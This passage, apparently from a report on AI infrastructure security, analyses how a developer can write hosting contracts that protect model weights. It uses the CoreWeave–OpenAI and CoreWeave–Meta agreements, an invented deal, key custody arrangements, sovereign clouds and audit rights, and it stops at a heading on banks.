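Checking five door entries can't rule out a bribed technician, for the same reason that an auditor's sample can't, but it can show whether the records exist and whether the controls resemble their description. DeepDelver's experience suggests that asking for evidence works. Their company's SOC 2 report satisfied customers who didn't look closely. Then some customers asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. The company had never had a penetration test, its risk assessment was Delve's standard one, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly.

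## Turning security requirements into contract duties

The developer in the invented deal now has written answers from the provider about which services, buildings and staff its reports cover, but those answers may not bind the provider. In their 2025 contract, CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed that terms in a questionnaire, a response to a request for proposals or a vendor onboarding process would not bind either of them. CoreWeave does warrant that, to its knowledge, it has given no inaccurate information about itself or its subcontractors, so a knowingly false answer would be a breach. But an answer such as "we review the badge list every month" creates no duty to keep reviewing it unless the parties write that duty into the contract.

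### The published agreements

CoreWeave signed its Meta agreement in December 2023 and its OpenAI agreement in May 2025, and filed both with the US securities regulator in September 2025. Both are master agreements, which set general terms and leave the machines, quantities and prices to separate order forms. CoreWeave filed the Meta agreement on the day it announced a Meta order worth up to $14.2 billion, which Bloomberg Law reported in *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025).

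The public versions have large gaps. CoreWeave replaced many figures and some longer passages with a bracketed asterisk. The missing details include the liability limits, the deadlines for reporting a security incident and the time each side has to fix a breach. CoreWeave also left out the attachments, since American securities rules allow companies to omit attachments that aren't material to investors. Both agreements have an exhibit called "Security Standards", but only its title is public.

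A control that is missing from the public text may therefore still be in the deal. The main text of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI partly describes its security exhibit, which sets out an information security program and minimum standards, has terms on deleting OpenAI's data, and lets OpenAI ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. Outsiders can't tell from this description whether the exhibit also requires two people to be present at a rack.

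CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists three more customer agreements, one with Microsoft from February 2023, one with Nvidia from April 2023, and an earlier one with OpenAI from March 2025. CoreWeave attached the Microsoft agreement to its IPO registration filing of March 3, 2025. That agreement was commercially the most important at the time, since Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, according to Fortune (2025). The annual report marks all five agreements as having redactions and omitted attachments. Other deals are even less public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Anthropic described a multibillion-dollar contract but declined to give precise financial terms.

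### Five ways to word a duty

New York law governs both the Meta agreement and the 2025 OpenAI agreement. To win damages under that law, a customer generally has to show that a contract existed, that the customer met its own obligations, that the provider broke a term, and that the breach caused a loss. The wording of the duty largely determines how hard the breach is to prove.

| Form of duty | Possible wording in the invented deal | What the developer must prove |
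|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | The provider shall use appropriate safeguards | What a careful provider would have done, and that this one did less |
| Industry standard | Safeguards shall be no less rigorous than industry standards | Which standard applies, what it requires and where the provider fell short |
| Named certificate | The provider shall hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the hall | That the certificate lapsed or left out the hall |
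| Specific control | Two people shall be present whenever anyone opens a rack | That someone opened a rack alone |
| Measurable outcome | No drive shall leave the hall intact | That an intact drive left the hall |

Suppose a contractor with an approved work request opens a rack alone and takes a drive that holds the customer's model weights. Under a duty of reasonable care, each side would hire experts, and the provider's expert would point out that competing providers also send technicians alone. A duty to follow industry standards might be even less useful to the customer, because SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 let providers design their own controls, and this provider followed its own.

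The certificate duty is easy to check, but the provider probably still has its certificate. Even if the certificate had lapsed the month before the theft, the developer would struggle to show that the lapse caused it. With the two-person rule, the door log and the video show only one person at the rack, and it isn't hard to argue that a colleague would have stopped him.

An outcome duty looks best for the developer, which only has to show that the drive left. Providers have good reason to resist such duties, which would make them insurers against every attacker, including intelligence agencies. A breach can also be hard to prove. A stolen weights file is identical whichever building it came from, so a developer that keeps copies in three places may be unable to show which copy was stolen. Outcome duties work best for things both sides can count, such as drives or the hours taken to cancel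 a departing employee's badge.

A provider may accept limited responsibility for outcomes. In the Microsoft agreement, CoreWeave promised to cover third-party claims over a security incident, except to the extent that Microsoft or its people caused it. Microsoft wouldn't have to prove that CoreWeave had broken any standard, but the promise doesn't cover Microsoft's own losses.

Specific controls can also become outdated over the five years of the hypothetical deal. A provider that carries out every listed control has complied, even if attackers have since found a way around them. The developer should therefore keep a general duty of care as a backstop and write specific controls for the thefts it fears most.

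### OpenAI's minimum, and the price of exceeding it

Section 4 of the OpenAI agreement combines several of these forms. CoreWeave must follow the security exhibit, meet industry standards for similar cloud services in the same locations, and maintain "appropriate" safeguards at least as rigorous as those it uses for its own and third parties' data. OpenAI is responsible for securing its own environment.

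The part of this minimum based on industry standards can rise over time, because CoreWeave must monitor those standards and adopt them as needed. If recognised standards for AI hosting began to require two people at every rack, OpenAI could expect the same without paying extra. OpenAI might also use the comparison with third parties' data to ask for equal treatment if CoreWeave ran a hall with stricter security for another customer. CoreWeave would probably answer that the other customer had paid for it.

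Anything stricter than the current minimum counts as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave has to provide the feature unless it is technologically or commercially impracticable, but both companies must first sign an order form or addendum that states the price. The price is CoreWeave's cost plus a margin, calculated much as it is for its other services. If CoreWeave calls the request impracticable and OpenAI disagrees, they meet within ten days to look for an alternative. The public text has no provision for what happens if they can't find one.

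The extra guards in the invented deal cost the provider $3 million a year. The margin in the OpenAI agreement isn't public, but Fortune gives CoreWeave's 2024 revenue as $1.92 billion and its operating income as $324 million, a markup of about 20% over operating costs. At that markup, the developer would pay $3.6 million a year for the guards, or 0.6% of its rent. Since the guards would save the developer an average of $5 million a year, they would be worth buying at any markup below 67%.

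This pricing rule is fair to the provider, because without it a customer could pay for an ordinary data hall and then demand a much more secure one. But it makes the developer pay for security beyond the industry norm, which includes most of the measures that RAND recommends against insiders and states. The developer should ask for prices before it signs, while it can still go to a competitor, because afterwards only the provider can add guards or other protections to the hall. A cost-plus clause limits the markup but not the estimate of the cost, so the developer should also ask to see the invoices.

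Meta has a weaker right to extra features. If CoreWeave decides a request is feasible, it "may choose" to provide the feature for an additional fee, which has no set formula.

### Meta's promise that security won't fall

CoreWeave warrants to Meta that it "will not materially decrease the security of the Service" during the contract. To prove that CoreWeave broke this promise, Meta would have to show that the service had become materially less secure, which is difficult without a detailed record of the original controls. A theft through a weakness that existed from the first day would not show any decrease in security. A developer that accepts such a promise should attach to the contract a dated list of the controls in place at signing.

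The remedies are also narrow. If CoreWeave breaks this warranty, Meta's "exclusive remedies" are to terminate the agreement and recover prepaid fees for the unused period. If the developer in the invented deal had accepted the same terms, paid $150 million in advance for a quarter and terminated after one month, it would have recovered $100 million for the two unused months, but nothing under that warranty for its stolen weights.

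CoreWeave also made security promises outside the warranty clause. It agreed to maintain an environment that meets "the standards of industry practice", to encrypt data in storage and in transit, and to follow the security exhibit. The agreement has a separate liability limit for breaches of the security section, which would be pointless if Meta could never claim damages for them. Meta can therefore probably sue for damages over these duties, even though the remedies for breach of the warranty are exclusive.

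A broadly worded liability exclusion for customer data could still cause trouble. Meta agreed that CoreWeave will not "in any way be liable for Processed Customer Data", while in OpenAI's version CoreWeave is not liable for "the content of" that data. OpenAI's wording protects a host whose customer uploads something illegal. Meta's could let the host's lawyers argue that stolen weights are also customer data, so the host is not liable for their theft. A developer should insist on OpenAI's narrower wording.

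### Access to the data

CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would not access, intercept, use, share or disclose OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to, and then only on legal advice and after written notice. Under the Meta agreement, CoreWeave may also access data when necessary to provide the service. Another clause reserves a right to "access and disclose information to a governmental body" for several purposes, including fixing technical issues and answering support requests. Because answering a support request rarely requires giving a customer's files to a government, CoreWeave could argue that the clause also lets its own staff look at them.

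The agreements differ partly because they cover different products. Meta's includes managed platforms, on which an engineer might have to open a customer's files to repair a fault, while OpenAI's covers bare metal. A developer that rents whole machines therefore has little reason to accept Meta's version.

Even OpenAI's version restrains CoreWeave more than it restrains a thief. CoreWeave agreed not to "permit" its staff and suppliers to reverse-engineer OpenAI's data or distribute copies to third parties. If a bribed technician did so anyway, CoreWeave could reply that it had forbidden this. The developer needs controls that would stop the technician, as well as CoreWeave's promise not to permit such acts.

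A developer that tests the provider's machines before signing should also check which terms apply. For example, CoreWeave has separate online terms for its ARENA service, under which customers promise not to use it in production. The developer can avoid putting its real weights under such terms by testing with a dummy file of the same size.

### Subcontractors and subsidiaries

CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to subcontract any part of the service, but needs OpenAI's approval only for "core" aspects. Meta's contract also has an express flow-down clause, which requires every subcontractor to agree to all the CoreWeave obligations that apply to that subcontractor.

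OpenAI relies more on holding CoreWeave responsible for its subcontractors. The public text of their contract requires CoreWeave to pass on confidentiality duties to anyone who receives OpenAI's secrets, but it has no general flow-down clause.

A flow-down clause gives the guard company a written duty, which makes the guards more likely to hear about it. But the guard company normally owes that duty to whoever hired it, so a developer that wants compensation still needs the provider to be liable for the guard company's failures. The developer in the invented deal should ask for both and define "subcontractor" to include the landlord, its guards and anyone else who can enter the hall unescorted.

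The provider may object that it signed its lease years ago and can't impose new duties on the landlord now. If so, the contract could require the provider to compensate with its own measures, such as a locked cage around the machines, and to add the missing duties when it renews the lease.

The company that owes the duties can also change. A financing document excerpted by Boardroom Alpha lists OpenAI's March 2025 agreement and an amendment to it. One party to the amendment is a "Co-Borrower", apparently a CoreWeave subsidiary that borrows money to buy machines. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, CoreWeave may assign the whole contract to an affiliate without OpenAI's consent. CoreWeave does need Meta's consent, but Meta cannot reasonably refuse an affiliate that passes its vendor checks and needs the contract to finance an order. Such a subsidiary may own little besides heavily mortgaged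 accelerators, so a developer should ask the parent company to guarantee the security duties.

### Conflicts between documents

A strict exhibit does little if a looser clause elsewhere overrides it. In the OpenAI agreement, the order form takes precedence, followed by the exhibits and then the main text, whereas in the Meta agreement the main text overrides the exhibits. If Meta's security exhibit banned CoreWeave staff from opening customer files, CoreWeave could cite the main text, which lets staff open them when the service requires it.

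OpenAI's order of precedence is safer for the customer, but it may not fully protect it. The clause in the CoreWeave agreement that makes OpenAI responsible for its own environment begins "Notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary". Because the exhibits are part of the agreement, a court would have to decide whether those words override the order of precedence.

In both contracts, the order form overrides everything else. The people who write order forms are often negotiating price and delivery dates, and they could weaken a security duty without noticing. The developer can prevent this by agreeing that an order form changes the security exhibit only if it identifies the clause being changed and the developer's head of security signs the form.

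### Ending the contract after a breach

Under each agreement, either side can terminate if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within a set number of days after written notice. In the OpenAI agreement, a party that is making its best efforts can get more time. CoreWeave redacted all of these periods.

The agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI lists some breaches that automatically count as material. They include material violations of the maintenance policy and any breach of the publicity clause, such as unauthorised use of the other company's logo. Breaches of the security standards aren't on the list, at least in the public text, so OpenAI would have to prove that such a breach was serious enough to be material.

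A provider's right to cure a breach also works poorly for theft, because the provider can repair a faulty door in a week but can't retrieve a copied file. If the breach was the faulty door, the provider has arguably cured it by repairing the door, and the developer has to stay in the contract. A contract can avoid that argument by listing breaches that can't be cured, such as the loss of an unencrypted drive that held weights.

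Even a developer with a clear right to leave would hesitate to use it. If the developer in the invented deal terminated after one year over a lapse that a court later found wasn't material, the developer would be the party in breach, with $2.4 billion of rent outstanding. Under the Meta agreement, a customer whose breach leads CoreWeave to terminate owes all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the machines or renting them to someone else. The developer would also have to find another cluster of the same size, possibly at short notice.

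Smaller remedies are more credible because a customer loses less by using them. Meta can limit or cut off CoreWeave's access to its data if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the agreement, or if CoreWeave won't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices. Meta can do this quickly and without going to court. But a developer whose weights are on the provider's machines would have to move them out to cut off access, and the CoreWeave agreement doesn't let Meta withhold or offset what it owes. In the invented deal, the developer would pay $50 million a month for an empty cluster unless the contract also suspended the rent.

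### Rewriting a vague duty

Suppose the provider's draft for the invented deal reads, "Provider shall handle storage media in an appropriate and secure manner." If a drive disappeared, the developer would have to prove what "appropriate" meant. The version below covers the same risk, using invented figures.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Duty | Every drive removed from the cluster stays in the hall until the provider destroys it |
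| Owner | The provider's hall manager, or a deputy named in writing |
| Deadline | Staff log the serial number within 1 hour of removal and destroy the drive within 7 days |
| Evidence | The log, a destruction record signed by two people, and a full list sent to the developer by the fifth working day of each month |
| Consequence | A $500,000 credit for any drive still missing 48 hours after someone notices; if it held weights and is missing after 14 days, the developer may terminate without a further cure period |

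The developer can check this duty by comparing the number of drives removed with the number destroyed or in storage. If the cluster has 25,000 drives and 1% fail each year, staff will remove about 21 a month. If 21 were removed in one month and the records show 19 destroyed and one in locked storage, one is missing. The developer can count the removals without relying on the provider's log, because it manages the operating system on bare-metal machines and can read the serial number of every installed drive.

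The size of the credit needs a justification because New York courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but refuse to enforce a penalty. If one missing drive in 2,000 led to the theft of the $1 billion weights, the average loss per missing drive would be $500,000. The developer should record that reasoning and let the provider deduct the credit from any damages it later pays for an actual theft. The provider may object to paying $500,000 when a drive was only mislabelled, so the draft gives it 48 hours to find the drive.

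Under the new wording, a technician could still copy a drive before logging it and then hand it over for destruction. No inventory would reveal the copy, because every serial number would match. The copy would be useless to him only if the drive was encrypted and he couldn't get the key.

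## Restricting key custody, staff and location

The developer has to decide who holds the encryption key for its weights and who may work on the machines that use the key. It also has to know which governments can give orders to the key holder or to those workers.

### Who holds the key

Systems usually encrypt a large file in two steps. They encrypt the file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key. The server stores the encrypted data key beside the file. To open the file, the server sends the encrypted data key to a key service, which decrypts it with the master key and sends it back. Whoever controls the master key therefore decides who can read the stored file. The master key normally stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device.

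With provider-managed keys, the provider creates the master key and uses it whenever an authorised server sends a request. Julien Lépine, AWS's representative in France, testified under oath at an Assemblée nationale hearing that AWS does this by default at no charge (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). A technician who steals a drive can't read the data, because the key isn't on it. The arrangement offers less protection against the provider, or against a government that orders the provider to decrypt. AWS claims on the *Frequently Asked Questions* page for its European cloud that its operators have no technical means of accessing customer data in its key service. If so, a curious employee can't get at that data, but the customer depends on AWS's own software to keep him out.

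With customer-managed keys in the provider's system, the developer sets the rules for using the master key and can disable it. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the Assemblée nationale that customers can be the only holders of their keys, that Microsoft can't access those keys, and that a customer who loses the key loses the data. But the provider still supplies the software that enforces the developer's rules, and could in principle change that software.

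With external custody, the developer keeps the master key in its own hardware or with another company. Arnaud David of AWS mentioned Thales and Devoteam as outside key holders. The key holder sees each request from a server and can refuse it, so without the key holder's cooperation the provider can hand over only encrypted data. An outside key holder is also a new target for thieves and for courts in its own country.

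| Arrangement | Who can decrypt stored weights | Who might have to obey an order | What withdrawing the key achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The developer's servers, and the provider unless its design prevents it | The provider, possibly without the developer's knowledge | The developer can't withdraw it alone |
| Customer-managed, in the provider's system | Anyone the developer authorises, and the provider if it can get around its own controls | The developer, and the provider as far as it is able | New requests fail if the provider's system works as promised |
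| External | Anyone the key holder authorises | The developer or the outside key holder | New requests fail, and stored copies and backups stay scrambled |

The last column assumes that nobody has kept a copy of the data key.

On bare metal, the developer runs the operating system, so it can encrypt the weights before writing them to a drive and use external key custody without the provider's help. The public text of the OpenAI agreement has no clause on key custody, but it makes OpenAI responsible for securing its own environment, which probably leaves encryption to OpenAI.

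External custody makes the cluster less reliable, because a server that restarts can't load the weights until the key service responds. The developer in the invented deal pays about $68,500 an hour in rent. If its key service failed during a restart of the whole cluster and took six hours to recover, the developer would waste about $411,000. That is a small loss compared with a file worth $1 billion, but it is a good reason to run a second key service in another building. At the French hearing, neither Limantour nor Lépine knew what share of customers used the strictest arrangements.

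### Weights already in memory

Once a server has loaded the decrypted weights into its accelerators' memory, it no longer needs the key, so withdrawing the key has no effect on those weights until the server restarts.

Suppose the hypothetical cluster is running 200 copies of the model when the developer discovers an intruder and disables the master key. All 200 copies stay readable in memory, so the developer also has to shut the machines down. It can do this through the operating system unless the intruder controls the operating system or the management network. If the intruder has already taken the data key from memory, he can decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights he made earlier. Re-encrypting the weights under a new data key protects only copies made after the change.

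Hardware can reduce this exposure. Limantour told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft's confidential computing makes data readable only inside the processor and checks the software and firmware versions before releasing a key. The provider still houses and repairs the equipment that contains the readable weights.

External custody therefore stops a technician who copies a drive, but not one who attaches equipment to a running server.

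### Choosing and supervising staff

A contract can restrict who gets near the machines. The most common restriction is screening, which requires the provider to check a person's identity, work history and criminal record before giving them access. Privacy law often prevents the provider from sharing the results, so the developer should ask for a dated confirmation for each person that lists the checks done. A check can't detect a bribe accepted two years later, so the contract should also require repeat checks.

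Citizenship terms are harder for a private company to impose. AWS is adding EU citizenship to its hiring requirements for the people who operate its European cloud, so that they have "enduring ties to the EU". But in the United States, employers generally can't reserve jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. An American developer would usually take less legal risk by specifying where people work and which checks they must pass. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave promises to cover third parties' claims over its interview and hiring practices, which may be there because of discrimination claims.

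A named-staff clause limits access to people on an agreed list, which the developer can compare with the door log and the administrator accounts. A removal clause lets the developer require the provider to take someone off the cluster. It should set a deadline for cancelling the person's badge and logins, perhaps one hour, and the provider can show the time of each cancellation. The provider can still employ the person elsewhere, which makes the clause easier to accept than a right to have someone dismissed.

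The two-person rule guards against staff who passed every check but are still willing to steal. Suppose the invented hall has 30 technicians and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one is willing is 26%, and the chance that at least two are is under 4%. Those two would also have to work the same shift and each learn that the other was willing. The provider can make this less likely by assigning pairs at random, because friends who always work together are not independent checks on each other. Door logs and video can show that two people were present, but not that the second was watching the first.

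The public text of the OpenAI agreement covers little of this. CoreWeave promises staff with enough experience, skills and expertise, but the word "screening" appears only among OpenAI's own duties to protect its account. The unpublished security exhibit may well contain more.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Under escorted access, an approved person supervises someone who lacks approval. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had relied on this for nearly a decade while engineers in China helped maintain sensitive Defense Department systems. Because only US citizens with security clearances may access the department's most sensitive data, Microsoft used American "digital escorts". According to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025), the escorts relayed the engineers' fixes to the systems.

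ProPublica found that the escorts had clearances but often lacked the expertise to police the engineers' work. If an escort had ten minutes to review a 300-line script, they would have two seconds a line, and more time wouldn't help an escort who couldn't read the script.

The engineers' location mattered because Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data. Experts told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company can hardly resist a direct request from the security forces. Even an honest engineer could therefore be a risk. ProPublica found that the arrangement left data vulnerable to hacking, not that anyone had stolen it.

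Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud services, but said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. It confirmed that it had used similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, but wouldn't tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the defense work or whether escorting would continue.

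ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports that the rules that followed in September ban vendors from using China-based personnel on department systems and require a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. These rules are narrower than Hegseth's statement, since the record requirement implies that some foreign engineers may still do maintenance.

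A developer can close the same gap in its own contract by defining "access" to include telling someone else what to type. The provider should record every command with the names of the person who gave it and the person who typed it, and should use only escorts skilled enough to write the commands themselves. The contract should also forbid any support arrangement that it doesn't list. Using foreign engineers whom the security plan left out would then be a breach of contract.

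### Where the data and the support staff are

A promise to keep data in Germany may cover only the drives. Suppose the data hall in the invented deal is in Germany, but the provider's on-call engineers work in India, its monitoring system is in the United States and its backups go to Ireland. During a shortage, the provider moves some computation to Norway. The drives never leave Germany, yet people or authorities in four other countries may be able to access the weights or information about the weights.

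Support access is easy to overlook because it can expose data abroad without anyone moving the files. An engineer in India who opens a console on a German server can read what is on the screen. Telemetry, the measurements that machines send to their operator, consists mostly of temperatures and error counts. But after a crash, a server may save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, and that copy can include weights. The OpenAI agreement limits CoreWeave to statistics about its own performance, such as uptime and security events, which must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's data. It also requires CoreWeave to follow a "zero retention policy" for customer data. The public text doesn't restrict which countries the statistics may be sent to.

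The Cloud Security Alliance also points out that ordinary AWS regions around the world rely on a management system in the United States, so a customer that runs everything in Europe still depends on that system. Definitions of a region vary as well. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft's "EU Data Boundary" is meant to keep customers' data in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, which includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland.

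The developer should therefore write separate terms for storage, processing, support, telemetry and backups. If it bases its contract on the OpenAI agreement, it could list the hall's address and the permitted support countries as "Technical Specifications" in the order form, because CoreWeave can't change those without the customer's written consent.

Strict location terms can also put data at risk. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, AWS helped move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian authorities to safety within hours, according to Lépine. A clause forbidding any move would have kept the data within range of missiles. The developer could agree on a reserve site in advance and let the provider send only encrypted copies there.

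### Sovereign and dedicated clouds

Cloud companies sell packages of such restrictions to European customers as "sovereign" clouds. The packages differ most in who owns the operator.

Amazon owns the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 and is physically and logically separate from other AWS regions (Amazon, 2026). German companies run it, and customers in the EU contract with an AWS company in Luxembourg. Microsoft instead supplies technology to Bleu, which the French companies Orange and Capgemini created, and Google supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls. Google's public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told the Assemblée nationale that Google has a 5% stake in S3NS and an observer's seat on its board, without a vote or a veto.

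The French offerings are aimed at SecNumCloud, a qualification that France's cybersecurity agency, Anssi, grants to cloud services for sensitive data. It covers both technical security and protection from foreign law. Its ownership rules limit shareholders based outside the EU to 24% individually and 39% collectively. Google's 5% stake is below both limits, though Google itself could not qualify.

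| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Bleu | S3NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Amazon, through German companies | Orange and Capgemini | Thales, with 5% held by Google |
| Staff | EU residents working in the EU, with a gradual move to EU citizens only | Bleu's own operation, outside Microsoft's control | Thales's engineers, with Google kept out |
| Keys | AWS-managed by default, with customer-held keys available | Microsoft's witness had no details of Bleu's set-up | Thales adds security layers that Google can't access; the witness didn't describe key custody |
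| Certification | SOC 2 and C5 reports and seven ISO certificates | Not yet SecNumCloud-qualified in May 2026 | SecNumCloud since December 2025 |

C5 is a set of cloud security criteria from the German government. AWS announced those reports and certificates as a first milestone. It has also written its own "Sovereign Reference Framework". As with a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor tests commitments that the provider chose. AWS also plans to run the European cloud for several hours without its connection to the company's global network, which may be more informative.

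S3NS's SecNumCloud qualification covers about 30 infrastructure, platform and container services. Its AI services were due only later in 2026, so a developer would have to confirm that the qualification covers them and the accelerators they run on. AWS has made open-weight models available in its European cloud, but anyone can download those models, so this is little evidence that the cloud can protect secret weights.

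A customer can also rent or buy dedicated equipment. AWS staff run each Dedicated Local Zone for a single customer, in that customer's building or one of AWS's. Microsoft's Azure Local can run without a connection to Microsoft, in the customer's data center and on hardware the customer owns. Google also sells a disconnected system. Disconnection removes the provider's remote access, but the customer must find its own technicians and guards.

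### Whether a local contract can resist a foreign order

The main argument for sovereign clouds concerns the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. ActuIA, a French AI news site, explains that the law allows American authorities to demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. AWS points out that it applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, wherever the provider is headquartered, so a European host with an American office may be subject to it too.

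On June 10, 2025, two Microsoft France executives testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the questions concerned data from the purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls. Carniaux was asked whether he could guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the American government without France's explicit agreement. Kunert, in The Register, quotes his answer: "No, I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before."

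The three American companies defended themselves before the Assemblée nationale in May 2026. De Bilbao said a judge must approve any CLOUD Act request for content, based on probable cause that the content includes evidence of a serious crime. She said Microsoft contests such requests in court and has never given a foreign authority data from a French public-sector customer, though it had one case involving a private company in the past three years. She added that Microsoft can't hand over readable data if the customer holds the key under confidential computing. David said AWS had never given the American government content belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that a provider can supply only what it can technically access. Lescazes said Google obeys judges in the countries where it operates.

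The members of parliament weren't satisfied. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the companies would have to comply once they had lost every appeal. She tried three times to get a yes or no from Microsoft or AWS, got neither, and took the answer to be yes. The chair, Philippe Latombe, also doubted that companies could publish exact counts when some orders are secret. Google publishes only ranges, such as 0 to 500, for orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

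Chatelain is right about the law, because a contract between a European customer and a European subsidiary can't cancel an American statute that binds the parent company. The contract can still require the provider to notify the customer of an order, challenge it and disclose as little as possible. The companies' technical argument is good, at least for stored files with external keys, but it is weaker for weights in use. It also depends on the system staying as it is, and a parent company that writes the software might be able to change the system, whether or not a court could force the company to.

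Ownership makes a difference here. The managing directors of AWS's German company must act in that company's interests, and its staff have the full source code. But German law generally allows the owners of such a company to give its directors lawful instructions. At S3NS, Google leaves each update on a quarantine server, and Thales, which can read the code, decides whether to install it. Google would therefore still need a French company's cooperation to carry out an American order, unless a hidden change got past Thales's engineers, who have the demanding job of reviewing a continuous stream of updates.

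A sovereign cloud does little to protect an American developer from the US government, which can order the developer itself to hand over the weights. The developer should worry more about the country where the data hall is. De Bilbao noted that an EU member state can also order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is stored, under the EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation. The developer should list the countries that have authority over the provider, its parent company, the landlord, the support staff and the key holder, and decide whether it can accept each one.

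### Compelled disclosure in the OpenAI agreement

The agreement lets CoreWeave disclose OpenAI's data in response to a subpoena or "law enforcement demand". CoreWeave must help OpenAI seek a protective order to keep the material confidential. Under the confidentiality section, CoreWeave may disclose only the part that its lawyers consider legally required, and OpenAI pays for any effort to prevent the disclosure. CoreWeave isn't liable for complying if it gives lawful notice and a reasonable time to respond.

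The clauses on notice differ slightly. The section on customer data requires written notice before any disclosure, with no exception for secret orders. The confidentiality section requires only "commercially reasonable efforts" to notify, and only where the law permits. Model weights are probably both customer data and confidential information, so each side could cite the clause it prefers. If a court forbade CoreWeave to tell anyone, the order would prevail over either clause, and OpenAI might not learn of the disclosure until long afterwards. External custody helps because an order to produce readable weights from storage would have to go to whoever holds the key.

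The public text also doesn't limit "law enforcement demand" to particular countries. A developer that stores its weights in a foreign data hall could narrow the clause to binding orders from courts in named countries. The provider would still have to obey local law, but the developer could require the provider to report any other demand immediately and refuse it as far as the law allows.

A government can also order the provider to cut off the service. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service if a law enforcement order expressly requires it or a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a binding demand. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately where the law allows, and help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order. OpenAI generally owes no fees for the suspended service, unless its own breach was the sole cause. On similar terms, a ten-day suspension would save the developer in the invented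 deal about $16.4 million in rent, but its weights would stay on machines it couldn't access.

The developer should agree with its lawyers in advance on when it may withdraw the key. Withdrawing it after a suspected theft is ordinary security, but withdrawing it after a court has ordered someone to preserve or produce the weights could count as obstruction.

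## Negotiating audit, inspection and penetration-testing rights

The developer in the invented deal now has terms on keys, staff and locations, and it needs a way to check whether the provider keeps to them. A customer has no general right to enter its provider's building or attack its network, so it can inspect and test only what the contract allows.

### From reading reports to attacking the system

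The table lists seven kinds of access, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What it can reveal | Cost to the developer | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | What an outside auditor checked, often months ago | A few hours | Almost nothing |
| Written questions | How the provider says it runs this hall | A few days | Staff time for each questionnaire |
| Pooled audit | How well the controls that all customers share work | A share of the auditors' time and fees | One long audit in place of many |
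| Scheduled visit | Walls, cages, cameras, and whether staff can explain their work | Fees and travel | Preparation and escorts |
| Unannounced visit | What staff do on an ordinary day | The same, and some wasted trips | Escorts at short notice, and the risk of impostors |
| Log access | Every recorded entry, login and drive removal | Someone to read the logs | Setting up the feed and protecting staff privacy |
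| Adversarial testing | Whether a control stops a skilled person who tries to beat it | Specialist fees and possible outages | Possible outages, and outsiders who know its weaknesses |

Advance notice matters most when an inspection is checking staff habits. Suppose technicians in the invented hall ignore the two-person rule on one shift in ten. On a scheduled visit, the inspectors will almost certainly see two people at the rack. Four unannounced visits a year would have a 34% chance of catching at least one violation, and twelve would have a 72% chance. The full door log would show every shift on which one person badged in alone, as long as everyone who entered used a badge. A scheduled visit is enough to detect a missing cage wall, because the provider can't build one with ten days' notice.

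Log access is most useful if the provider sends a copy of each entry to the developer's own system as events happen. An insider who later deletes an entry from the provider's log can't delete the developer's copy.

### What ordinary cloud customers get

Amazon, Microsoft and Google generally give ordinary customers the weakest of these rights. Customers can download audit reports, but the standard terms include no general right to inspect a data center. Their data protection addenda go further because European privacy law requires some right to audit how a supplier handles personal data. Under Amazon's addendum, the customer agrees to exercise that right by having Amazon commission its usual outside auditors. Microsoft and Google allow additional audits in some cases, once the two sides agree on scope, timing and any fees. A developer would struggle to use this right to check how a provider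 handles its model weights, because weights aren't obviously personal data. All three companies revise their terms online, so a buyer should read the version in force when it signs.

They also generally let customers run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on the systems those customers operate, but not on other customers' systems or the underlying infrastructure. On bare metal, a developer with such terms could test its own operating system but not the management network, even though it would learn more from testing the network.

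### What banks get under European law

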